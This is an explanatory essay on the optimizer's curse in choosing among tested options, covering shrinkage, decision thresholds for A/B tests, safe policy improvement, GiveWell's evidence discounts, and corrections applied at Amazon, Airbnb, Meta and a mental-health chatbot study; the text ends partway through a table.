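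A tiny mistake should count for less than a large one. Tetenov reports that a minimax-regret decision-maker who accounts for the size of mistakes would have to weight losses 102 times as heavily as gains to choose a 5% test, and 970 times as heavily to choose a 1% test. A weight of 3 gives a 34% test, which requires an estimated gain of only 0.41σ, where σ is the standard error of the estimate. Ordinary loss aversion therefore supports a lower bar than the conventional tests set.

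A checkout page that leaked customers' card numbers might deserve a weight of 102, but even a strict test of orders would not detect the leak. If the shop fears a harm that the test doesn't measure, it should check for that harm directly.

### Replacing a policy that works

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding good results, have developed this position into a set of methods called safe policy improvement. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A company may have a working policy and records of its performance, and want to find a better one without testing worse ones on its customers.

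In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement, which uses lower confidence bounds to guard against doing worse than the existing policy. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the general requirement as

Pr(V_new ≥ V_old − ζ) > 1 − δ

where V is a policy's true value, δ is the permitted risk of error and ζ is the largest acceptable loss. With ζ = 0, the new policy must be at least as good as the old one. With a positive ζ, the requirement is only that it should not be much worse, so a small estimated gain may be enough.

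The requirement can apply to each part of a policy separately. A 2019 method by Laroche and colleagues departs from the old policy only where there is enough data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the threshold as the number of times a particular action in a particular situation must appear in the records. With this method, a shop that has seen thousands of phone users but only 12 tablet users might switch to a new page for phone users and keep the old one for tablet users.

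*SNPL* (2025) adds guardrails, which are measures that a new policy must not damage. It discards weak candidates, calculates corrected lower bounds for the rest, and keeps only policies whose bounds are above zero on every measure. It then picks the one with the highest estimated value on the main goal. A shop could use this method to require evidence about returns and complaints as well as orders.

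*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers to a question and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the score of the chosen answer kept rising with N, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, because the more answers there are, the more likely it is that the highest score results from a scoring error.

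One way to choose N is to take the value with the highest estimated accuracy. Another is to take the value with the highest lower bound on its improvement over a single answer, and to use a single answer if no bound is positive. With enough data, both methods find the best N among those considered, but only the second guarantees that the choice probably won't reduce accuracy compared with a single answer. The bounds account for the number of values compared.

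Ranking options by their lower bounds penalises noisy estimates, as shrinkage does. Of the two rival pages, the one that tested at 3 with noise of 1 has a lower bound of 1.04, and the one that tested at 5 with noise of 3 has a lower bound of −0.88. The shop would choose the first page by either method.

### Honest estimates for winners

Passing a test does not remove the optimizer's curse, as the bolder redesigns showed. Deng, Li and colleagues found the same kind of inflation in 1,026 experiments by one product team (*On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, 2021). They randomly split each experiment in two and selected the 168 whose first half had a p-value below 0.1. The estimated effects in these 168 were generally smaller in the second half. The drop was larger in experiments with fewer users and smaller for the largest effects.

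Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, developed corrected estimates and confidence intervals that need no prior. One version conditions on which option won. The winning page's estimate must have been above the runner-up's, so the correction uses only the part of the normal curve above that point. Suppose the winner tests at 5 with σ = 2. The corrected estimate is 4.9 if the runner-up tested at 1, but 2.9 if the runner-up tested at 4, because a narrow win is more likely to be due to luck. Ordinary shrinkage with a known prior would make the same correction in both cases.

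Conditional intervals become extremely wide when the top options have similar estimates. An alternative called projection widens the interval enough to cover every option at once, much as a Bonferroni correction does. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid, which uses the conditional method but limits the interval to values that projection allows.

The main example is JOBSTART, a training scheme for American high-school dropouts that researchers tested at 13 sites. At the San Jose site, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The other 12 sites showed no significant gain. When the Department of Labor tried the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, with a standard error of $1,315.

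Andrews and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse alone cannot explain the disappointing results. In simulations based on the original results, the winning site's estimate was too high about 85% of the time, and conventional 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But the conditional and hybrid corrections hardly changed the actual San Jose estimate. Andrews and colleagues suggest that San Jose's connections with local employers may have mattered.

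In another example, they chose neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas where children from poor families seemed likely to earn more as adults.

| Method | Average estimated gain in adult income, percentile points | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The hybrid correction reduces the estimated gain by about a sixth, but the evidence for moving is still strong. This example also gives some reason to distrust priors. When Andrews and colleagues estimated a normal prior from the data, the resulting intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. On average, they contained it least often where the normal curve fitted badly.

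Held-out data would also give an unbiased estimate, but it would leave less data for choosing, which makes the choice worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, using half of the data to choose a site and half to measure it reduced the average true effect of the chosen site by over 25%. Berman and colleagues give a formula for this loss when there are two options. If one page is better than another by one standard error of the full-data comparison, choosing with all the data gives an expected regret of 0.16 times that standard error, and choosing with half the data raises it to 0.24 times.

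Their simulations show that the best correction depends on its purpose.

| Aim | Options equally good | Modest difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unbiased figure for the chosen option | cross-fitting | cross-fitting | no correction |
| A reliable confidence interval | sample splitting | hybrid or empirical likelihood | no correction |
| Choosing the better option | makes no difference | no correction | no correction |

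Cross-fitting means choosing on one half of the data and measuring on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Empirical likelihood is a way to calculate intervals without assuming normally distributed errors.

Berman and colleagues also simulated tests like those on Optimizely, a platform for website experiments, assuming that 82% of new versions had no effect. Picking the version with the highest uncorrected average again gave the lowest regret, whether there were two versions or ten. This result applies when no version is favored at the start, so it doesn't settle how much evidence a company should need before it abandons a well-tested default. For that decision, Berman and colleagues warn that corrections make estimates noisier, so a company that insists on proof may reject a version that is actually better.

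### Whether 5% is the right level

The fixed level is hardest to defend when the shop knows its prior. For the redesigns that are worse than the default on average, requiring proof was much better than having no bar, but it earned less than half as much as the Bayesian bar. The next table compares the two bars at several noise levels, assuming changes are free.

| Noise σ | Bayesian bar | Average gain | Test bar, 1.96σ | Average gain |
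|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 1.96 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.030 | 3.92 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.002 | 7.84 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 18.0 | under 0.001 | 11.76 | −0.002 |

The threshold for passing the test rises in proportion to σ, while the Bayesian threshold rises with σ². The test is therefore too strict when measurements are precise and too lenient when they are very noisy. At σ = 6, more than half of the pages that pass are worse than the default, because a significant result from a very noisy test is weak evidence when most proposals are bad.

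Records from two companies, including eBay, suggest that a 5% significance threshold was too strict for them. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, fitted a fat-tailed prior to experiments that eBay ran in 2016. The average change lowered revenue by about 0.02%, and the standard error of a typical test was 0.30 percentage points. The best threshold for adopting a change was an estimated gain of 0.04% (a one-sided p-value of 0.45), whereas a one-sided 5% test would have required 0.49%.

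They also suggest a reason for the convention. Teams at eBay often modified a rejected feature and tested it again, nine times or fewer in 99% of cases. Dividing 0.45 by nine gives the usual level of 0.05, which might therefore serve as a rough guard against repeated tries. If the modifications make no real difference, a better solution is to combine all the tests of a feature into one weighted average and apply a single threshold to it.

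*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2021) examined 699 experiments on Amazon's supply chain. Amazon's standard rule was to adopt a change only if its estimate was more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The researchers used half of the products in each experiment to decide whether to adopt the change and the other half to measure the value of that decision. The best cutoff was about −1.2 standard errors, with a confidence interval from −2.4 to 0.4, and it more than doubled the estimated financial gain.

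A negative cutoff makes sense if the average proposal is better than the default. Since the interval includes zero and small positive values, the data are much stronger evidence against the conventional bar than for adopting changes that tested badly. Tripuraneni and colleagues also say that acting on every positive estimate is not automatically sensible.

A cutoff that scored best on past experiments may have done so partly by luck. To check this, the researchers went through the experiments in date order and set the cutoff for each using only earlier ones. Cutoffs set this way still earned more than twice as much as Amazon's standard rule.

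Neither study subtracts the cost of making a change, so both describe the best threshold for changes that cost nothing. Even a small cost can justify a much stricter threshold, as it did at Bing.

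## The case against setting the bar by formula

eBay, Amazon and Microsoft could calculate their thresholds because each had a long record of comparable experiments. A foundation choosing between malaria nets and research to prevent pandemics has no such record. Some people who fully accept the optimizer's curse doubt that anyone in this position should use a formula to correct for it.

A shop that has tested only five pages has a milder form of the problem. Suppose its noise is 1, each change costs 0.1, and its staff disagree about the prior. The table shows the bar that the earlier formula gives for nine guesses about the prior. Five tests could not rule out any of these guesses.

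| Average proposal (μ) | Bar if τ = 0.3 | Bar if τ = 0.5 | Bar if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The highest bar is 17 times the lowest. A page that tests at +1 passes under five of the nine guesses, so whether it passes depends on the staff's opinions about the prior.

### Rough estimates and intuition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering donors who multiplied several guesses together to estimate what each charity achieved, then favoured the charity with the highest estimate. He agreed that donors should shrink such estimates towards a prior, but thought they could rarely do it well with an explicit calculation.

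Karnofsky's example of a workable calculation came from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It scored a beer with v reviews and an average rating of R as

(v × R + m × C) / (v + m)

where C was the average for all beers, 3.66 out of 5, and m was 10. In effect, every beer started with ten average reviews. One five-star review gave a beer a score of 3.78, and a hundred gave it 4.88. This is ordinary shrinkage, with a weight of v/(v + m) on the beer's own ratings. But the site did not explain why m was 10 and not 1 or 100, and Karnofsky recalled that an earlier reduction in m had lifted little-known beers above famous ones.

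BeerAdvocate at least knew how good the average beer was. A donor considering a charity that treats children for parasitic worms must decide whether to compare it with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and doesn't know how good the average charity is in any of these groups.

A reader, David Barry, showed that the spread in cost-effectiveness also matters a great deal. He supposed that a charity saving a life for $100 was more cost-effective than 95% of its field. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000.

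Karnofsky also distrusted rule-of-thumb discounts. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims an effect of X on evidence so poor that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The posterior mean is then X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.000001 for a claim of a million. A donor who assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim of a million is worthless may feel cautious, but still values it at 100. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that normal and log-normal curves are the wrong model for such extreme claims.

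Karnofsky preferred to rely on intuition, which can draw on more comparisons than anyone could write down, though he admitted that people can use it as an excuse to believe what they like. He tried to keep it in check by asking for more evidence when a decision required more money or effort, and by trusting conclusions backed by several unrelated lines of evidence. The formula supports the second practice. With a prior spread of 1 and noise of 2, a single estimate keeps 20% of its weight, but the average of four independent estimates keeps 50%. Averaging does little good if all four rest on the same mistaken assumption.

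Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the GiveWell post, wrote in its comments that the formula was better for showing why raw estimates mislead than for producing corrected ones. He accepted expected value as a goal, but compared calculating it explicitly to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth.

In 2014 Karnofsky named the alternative "cluster thinking". A cluster thinker looks at a decision from several perspectives, notes what each one implies and weighs these conclusions. A poorly supported perspective gets little weight, however dramatic its conclusion. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts for no more than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

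### Wrong-way reductions

Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), went further in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019). Smith was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers and often treat Bayesian correction as the answer to the optimizer's curse.

Smith took the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't have. Shrinking an estimate toward a prior is simple if you have a prior. But when nobody has measured the results of similar projects, finding one is at least as hard as judging the project, and an invented prior can make a guess look like a measurement.

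Smith illustrated this by trying to put a probability on scientists learning to emulate a whole human brain within Smith's lifetime. Smith first answered 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. Expected values calculated from the first two answers would differ by a factor of 100. Someone who ranks many causes using such guesses will tend to favour those where the guess happened to be high, and a prior guessed in the same way may not remove the error.

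Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either. Although this works for someone who knows a friend is waiting one block away but not in which direction, it can fail for a vitamin programme that uses three times the tested dose. An evaluator who assumes the benefit is equally likely to be more or less than proportional to the dose learns nothing about what the higher dose does, and would do better to ask an expert.

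Smith also criticised Karnofsky, arguing that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, even if they can't justify it well. Smith argued that if Karnofsky couldn't do that, his method was ordinary critical thinking, and calling it a Bayesian adjustment gave it undeserved authority.

Rather than another formula, Smith recommended studying the subject, funding projects whose results people can soon measure, and favouring options that look good under several models. Malaria nets are one such option because they reduced deaths in randomised trials, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and separate studies support each step from insecticide to fewer bites. Smith also conceded that Bayesian correction may be "an excellent solution" for organisations with many past estimates and precisely measured results.

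### A correction that works when the spreads are known

titotal tried the standard correction on the simulated charities described earlier. With a true spread of 100 lives per million dollars, the well-evidenced estimates (noise of 50) keep a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones (noise of 200) keep 0.2. A speculative programme therefore has to score four times as high as a well-evidenced one to rank equally.

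With the correction, the evaluator picked a well-evidenced programme 90% of the time, whereas before it had usually picked a speculative one. 75% of its choices between the two kinds were right, compared with about 30% before. It also saved more lives on average than it would have by always funding the best-looking programme of either kind.

The simulated evaluator knew both spreads exactly. If it had believed that the noise in the speculative estimates was 100 instead of 200, it would have given them a weight of 0.5. The best-looking of 15 speculative programmes would then have had an average corrected score of 194, against 155 for the best-looking of 15 well-evidenced ones. The evaluator would usually have funded the speculative programme, expecting it to save 194 lives when it would actually save 78.

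In practice, an evaluator sees only estimates, which mix true differences with errors. titotal points out that the data needed to separate the two exist mainly where the noise is small, which is where the correction matters least. An evaluator will correct too much if it forgets that follow-up research has already removed some of the exaggeration from the leading programmes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people who know little tend to make the opposite error, choosing a prior so wide that it leaves part of the inflation in place.

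Simpler remedies do badly in the same model. If all 30 programmes are speculative, the programme with the highest estimate has an average estimate of 457 lives saved per million dollars and a true average of 91. An evaluator who corrected for this by lowering every estimate equally would have to subtract 365 from each, and would still choose the same programme. Splitting the money among the top three reduces the average overstatement to 300, but also reduces the lives saved per million dollars to 75.

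Better measurement helps much more. Reducing the noise from 200 to 50 doubles the winner's true value, so the evaluator could spend up to half its budget on research and still do at least as much good. The errors also matter less if a few programmes are far better than the rest. One commenter on the forum version of *How we plan to approach uncertainty in our cost-effectiveness models* argued that the curse is not a serious problem for ranking when very large true effects are more common than very large errors.

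### GiveWell's discounts

GiveWell corrects its estimates one input at a time. It explained why in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023). Noah Haber, who had won one of its prizes for criticism, had suggested simulating the uncertainty in every input and judging each programme by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of the results. GiveWell replied that it had already reduced the inputs it doubted, so this would penalise the same uncertainty twice. It also thought its staff could more easily judge whether an effect on income was plausible than whether an overall cost-effectiveness estimate was.

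GiveWell's discounts vary with the evidence. It takes trial results for seasonal malaria medicine roughly at face value, keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, and keeps 13% of the measured effect of deworming on income.

The deworming figure comes mainly from one trial in Kenya, where treated children had about 11% higher income and spending as adults. Nobody has repeated the result, and it seems too large for the modest changes in schooling the researchers found. GiveWell (2017) described cutting the estimate roughly tenfold for "subjective conservatism" and another tenfold because children elsewhere have fewer worms. Cohen explains the later "replicability adjustment" of 13% in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*. GiveWell's prior was an effect of about 1%, and the trial raised its best guess to about 1.4%.

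These numbers give the trial a weight of about 4% and the prior the other 96%. With the same weights and a prior of 2%, the best guess would be 2.4% and deworming would look about two-thirds more valuable. Cohen acknowledges that the prior comes from a rough analysis with several subjective judgements. But the method avoids the fixed discounts that Karnofsky criticised. When Cohen applied it to three follow-up surveys separately, it retained 7% of the largest measured effect and 19% of the smallest.

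SoGive, another group of charity analysts, reached a different answer from much of the same evidence. In *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), SoGive asks what 100 perfect trials in the same setting would show when combined, and rejects two of GiveWell's three methods for answering this because they involve too much guesswork. SoGive's *Economic losers* estimates that deworming is 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19 times. This estimate is lower mainly because a treated child who later gets a better job may take it from someone else. GiveWell (2025) used a threshold of 10 times cash, which every programme in GiveWell's range would pass but most of SoGive's range would not.

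Adjusting inputs one at a time also makes it easy to miss some. GiveWell found that it had been using raw averages from very noisy tests of insecticide resistance, which led it to cut the estimated effect of malaria nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria.

titotal agrees that an extra correction for deworming would count the same doubt twice, but worries that GiveWell examines each programme in isolation and ignores its own selection of the best. By Dawid's argument, no further correction would be needed if every adjusted figure were a correct posterior mean. GiveWell admits that it cannot check this for most inputs, because nobody observes the true effects.

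### Deciding without a stated prior

Defenders of the formula reply that refusing to state a prior doesn't remove it from the decision. Suppose the shop's noise is 1, its changes cost 0.1 and its proposals have a spread of 0.5. A manager who adopts every page with a positive estimate is acting as if the average proposal were 0.125 better than the default, while one who insists on an estimate of 2 is acting as if it were 0.375 worse. Working out these numbers lets colleagues argue about which is more plausible.

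Christian Smith rejects inferring what people believe from how they act. Smith's Coverage Critic essay quotes Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people must turn all their uncertainty into probabilities to act. Smith answers that people can decide in other ways. The manager who requires an estimate of 2 may have no opinion about the average proposal, and the calculation shows only which opinion would justify the rule.

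A rough prior can still be useful. If the middle case in the table at the start of this section is correct, the best bar gains the shop 0.023 orders per 1,000 visitors for each proposal. A shop that misjudges the average proposal by 0.1 in either direction still gains at least about 80% of that. The lowest bar in the table gains about a third of it, and the highest gains almost nothing. Even these two bars are better than adopting every page with a positive estimate, which loses 0.004 orders per 1,000 visitors for each proposal.

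Using several models also protects a donor less than it seems to. Suppose a donor compares a proven programme worth 10 with a speculative one. Two models, with a combined weight of 99%, put the speculative programme at 1, and a third, with a weight of 1%, puts it at 100,000. The weighted average is about 1,001, so a donor who picks the programme with the highest average will choose the speculative one because of the model they trust least. Cluster thinking prevents this by weighing the models' recommendations instead of their values, so 99% of the weight favours the proven programme. But a donor who limits every extreme claim in this way will also dismiss the rare one that is true.

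Intuition is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Someone who funds whatever feels most promising is still choosing from a ranking that contains errors, and titotal thinks that replacing calculation with gut feeling would add errors and make the curse worse.

The argument for the formula is stronger when decisions are frequent and their results measurable. A shop that runs 200 tests can estimate its prior, predict the results of the next 50 and change the prior if the predictions are wrong. Relying on intuition instead would ignore this evidence. GiveWell is somewhere in between. Its 2025 deworming grant included dated forecasts, such as a 65% chance that Kenya's government would pay for some deworming activities in 2028 if outside support ended. Enough of these forecasts would show how reliable GiveWell's judgement is about such events, but not whether 13% was the right discount for deworming.

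The critics' argument is stronger for one-off, speculative decisions, such as how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Nobody can check the prior before deciding, and a small change in it can reverse the decision. If the noise is large compared with any plausible spread of true effects, a small positive estimate should barely change anyone's mind, whichever prior they choose. The case for acting then has to rest on something else, such as a second line of evidence or a trial cheap enough to abandon.

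## How often proposed changes work, and how far their gains fall when measured again

Companies and medical researchers have tested enough changes to show roughly how good the average one is. Shrinkage moves estimates towards that average, μ. With a normal prior, it therefore raises the estimated gain needed to justify a free change above zero only if μ is negative.

Most companies publish a success rate instead of μ, the average true effect of their changes, but the same success rate can go with a positive or negative μ. Suppose that at each of two shops, 10% of changes each gain one order per 1,000 visitors. The other 90% do nothing at the first shop, so its μ is +0.1. At the second shop they each lose 0.2, so its μ is −0.08. Only the second shop needs to require a minimum estimated gain before making a change that costs nothing.

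### Website experiments

In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) studied 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform for testing websites. About 70% of the effects were truly zero. Using three methods, they estimated that 18–25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false, as were 28–37% of those significant at the 10% level.

Of every 1,000 effects, about 700 are zero, and 5% of those, or 35, reach significance by luck. If those 35 are a fifth of all significant results, the tests detected about 140 of the 300 real effects. Larger tests would detect more, but even if they found all 300, about a tenth of the significant results would still be false. Berman and Van den Bulte likewise attribute the false results more to the large number of ineffective changes than to the size of the tests.

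These results don't by themselves justify a bar, because an ineffective change does no harm if it takes no money or effort, but they matter a great deal when it does. Suppose 70% of changes do nothing and the rest are as likely to help as to harm, with a spread of 2.5 standard errors. The false share is then about 20% at the 5% level, and the bars are as follows, with everything in standard errors.

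| Cost of acting | Bar |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 |

The conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors is right here for a change that needs a true gain of about 0.8 standard errors to break even, but it is too strict for changes that need much less.

*Ranking by Lifts* (Basu and Berman, 2024) presents a rule for choosing among many tested changes. The rule ranks changes by the ratio of the expected gain to the cost of adopting a change wrongly, and limits the share of false discoveries.

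A worthless change can also do harm by ending the company's search for a better one. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the tests stopped this way, the practice raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%. If a false discovery ends the search, they estimate that the company misses an improvement of 1.95%, which is larger than about three-quarters of the effects they observed. A company that keeps testing new pages after each success loses much less.

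Large technology companies report low success rates too. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects several of these rates and calculates how many apparent successes would be false. At a company where 10 of every 100 ideas are good, tests that detect 80% of real improvements will find 8 of them. The other 90 ideas each have a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, so they add 2.25 false successes, or 22% of all apparent successes.

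| Company | Success rate | False share if tests detect 80% of real gains | False share if they detect 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Kohavi and colleagues treat the success rates as rough estimates, because companies count successes differently. The calculation also wrongly assumes that every failed idea has no effect. According to slides by Dmitriev (2016), about a third of ideas tested at Microsoft were significantly positive, a third showed no significant difference and a third were significantly negative. Harmful ideas pass a strict test less often than ideas with no effect, so the table may overstate the number of false successes, but a harmful idea that does pass does more damage.

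If the gains and losses at Microsoft were of similar size, μ was close to zero. At Bing and eBay, the average change was very slightly harmful. The best bars for adopting free changes there were far below the conventional one. Berman and colleagues expect most challengers to a well-tested default to make no difference.

On less polished sites, the average effect of a change may be positive. Analytics Toolkit, a company that sells testing software, reviewed 1,001 experiments and found a median improvement of 0.1% and a mean of 2.1%. The typical change did almost nothing, so a few large successes must have raised the mean. A site with a record like this has no reason to require an estimated gain above zero for changes that cost nothing, but the gain from any other change should still cover its cost.

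### New medical treatments

In 2012 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published a review by Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues of how often new treatments beat established ones. It covered 743 randomised trials with 297,744 patients. The reviewers included only consecutive series of trials registered by the time each trial started, so that they could count failures as well as published successes.

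New treatments were slightly better than established ones on average. The odds or rate of the main bad outcome was about 9% lower, and the death rate was about 5% lower. Slightly more than half of new treatments were better, but few were much better.

Medical ethics helps explain why the split is so even. Doctors should randomise patients only when experts are unsure which treatment is better, so drugs already known to be better or worse should not be tested this way. Laboratory work and small early trials also rule out many bad ideas before a large trial begins. The average therefore describes treatments that reach a large randomised trial, not every promising compound.

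When μ is positive, the bar for a treatment that adds no expense or risk is below zero. Suppose new treatments reduce deaths by 5% on average, with a spread of 15 percentage points, and the noise in a trial is also 15 points. The formula gives a bar of −5%, so a hospital should adopt a new treatment even if slightly more patients died on it in the trial. Most doctors would reject this, and they may be right, because new treatments usually cost more and doctors know less about their rare side effects. Those are reasons to raise the bar to account for expense and risk. But to defend a high bar on grounds of shrinkage alone, someone would have to believe that new treatments tested in large trials are usually worse, and those reasons don't support that belief.

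### A 55% gain that nearly disappeared

Repeating an experiment is the most direct way to measure how much its result was overstated. In 2023 the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a test in which rounding the corners of buttons and other elements on a web page raised clicks by 55%. The test used 919 visits and had a p-value of 0.037. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites, with about two million or more users on each.

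| Test | Sample | Estimated increase in clicks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG (Norwegian DIY chain) | 2.3 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs (Norwegian hypermarket) | 2.0 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |

Readers could have predicted this by shrinking the original estimate of 55% toward the effects such tests usually find. The estimate had a standard error of about 27 percentage points, and people who run many such tests rarely see a change improve results by more than 2% or 3%. With a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the estimate shrinks to 0.08%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it shrinks to 0.3%. Experienced practitioners did about as well by judgement. Before any of the new results were in, the median prediction from 87 people who had each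 worked on more than ten tests was 0.1%.

Very large estimates can come from bugs as well as random noise. When the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on its donation box, the estimated effect was −15%. Staff thought this implausible and asked a statistician to investigate. The statistician found that a bug had disrupted how visitors were allocated to the two versions. A fat-tailed prior hardly shrinks very large estimates, so it does not protect against such errors, and someone has to check the experiment.

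### Adding up the gains at Airbnb and Amazon

Companies often add up the estimated gains of everything they launched in a year. Running more tests does not make this total more accurate. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias would persist even with an infinite number of experiments, as long as each one is finite. If the original shop adopted every page with a positive estimate, its estimated gains from 100 tests would total about 40 orders per 1,000 visitors, but its real gain would be about 4. After 1,000 tests, both totals would be ten times as large, so the estimate would still be ten times the real gain.

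Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction for such totals at Airbnb. If a company adopts changes with estimates above a bar k, a change with true effect θ adds an expected overstatement of

σ · φ((k − θ)/σ)

to the total, counting the overstatement as zero if the company rejects the change. This is the chance that the change passes multiplied by its average overstatement if it does. For a worthless page and a bar of zero, it is 0.4σ, because the page passes half the time and is then overstated by 0.8σ. The company doesn't know θ, so the simplest version of the correction uses the estimate x in its place, adds up the results for every test, including the failures, and subtracts the sum from the recorded total.

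The method needs no prior, but replacing θ with x introduces an error. For the bolder redesigns that are neutral on average, the correction removes about 75% of the overstatement when the bar is zero. When the bar is 3.92, it removes about 1.5 times the overstatement, turning a true gain of 0.04 per proposal into an apparent loss of 0.03. This happens because estimates are more spread out than true effects, so more of them lie close to a high bar, where the correction is largest. The correction also applies only to the total, so the company can't use it to identify which launches it overrated.

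When asked about Airbnb's problem, Gelman recommended a multilevel model in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*. Such a model estimates the prior and the individual effects together, so it shrinks each result separately.

In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied a normal prior to Amazon's tests from 2023 that met a standard launch rule. This shrank the total estimated gain to 41% of the original, so if the prior was right, the usual method overstated the gains by a factor of about 2.4.

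The correction also changed the ranking of Amazon's product groups. One group kept 58% of its recorded gain, which raised its share of the company's total gain by around 40%. Another kept only 20%, and its share fell by about half. If Amazon funded teams in proportion to their recorded gains, it would be rewarding some of them for running noisy tests.

The 41% is a prediction, because nobody repeated the launched tests. Kessler instead tried the method on simulated effects, with noise taken from real Amazon tests. The correction removed almost all the bias when the assumed prior matched the simulated one, and was usually still better than no correction when it didn't. It did worse than no correction only when the true spread of effects was more than twice the assumed spread, because it then shrank many real gains too much. Using a single prior for all 12 product groups could cause this problem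 in a group whose ideas vary much more than the others'.

### Repeated experiments at Meta

Meta's 167 repeated experiments are a better test, because the second result does not depend on anyone's prior. Uniform shrinkage brought the first results closer to the repeats, and shrinking large estimates less brought them closer still. Mudd and colleagues found that uniform shrinkage reduced the winners' estimates too much, because the normal prior was wrong in the tails, where the winners are.

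This comparison measures accuracy across all 167 experiments, so it doesn't show how much selection inflated the winners alone. In a shorter version of the paper, Mudd and colleagues also reported that the 90% intervals around the estimates covered 92% of the results without shrinkage and 91% with either kind of shrinkage. If selection had badly distorted this set of experiments, the intervals without shrinkage should have covered fewer of the results. Shrinkage clearly made the estimates more accurate, but this set can't show that it corrected a severe optimizer's curse.

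Their simulations show two other ways a prior can go wrong. With Meta's prior mean of zero, uniform shrinkage makes estimates too low if the average change is actually beneficial. Estimates are also too low if managers require a change to improve both clicks and revenue, but the analyst shrinks the revenue estimate without taking clicks into account. When true effects on clicks and revenue tend to go together, a good result on clicks is evidence that the revenue gain is real, and ordinary shrinkage leaves that evidence out.

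### Eight rounds of changes to a chatbot

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that rewrites another AI system's instructions. They used it on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight rounds, the agents studied recent conversations and proposed new instructions. Clinical experts reviewed the proposals, and the company then tested up to three on users for about 48 hours. Among those that passed its safety checks, the company adopted the one with the largest estimated increase in the share of users who came back the next day, if that estimate was above zero.

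Multiplying the measured gains together gives a total improvement of 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues recognised that selection had inflated this figure and fitted a normal prior to all 19 proposals they had tested, including those they rejected. The prior had a mean of +1.02% and a spread of 1.88 percentage points, while the average noise in a test was 3.05 points. Shrinking the measured gains towards the prior mean reduced the total to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A separate simulation of the selection process gave a total of 11.1%.

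The prior mean contributes a lot to the 13.2%. The last column of the next table repeats the calculation with a prior mean of zero and the same spread.

| Round | Measured gain | Noise | Gain after shrinkage | Gain if the prior mean were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00 | 1.63% | 0.7% |
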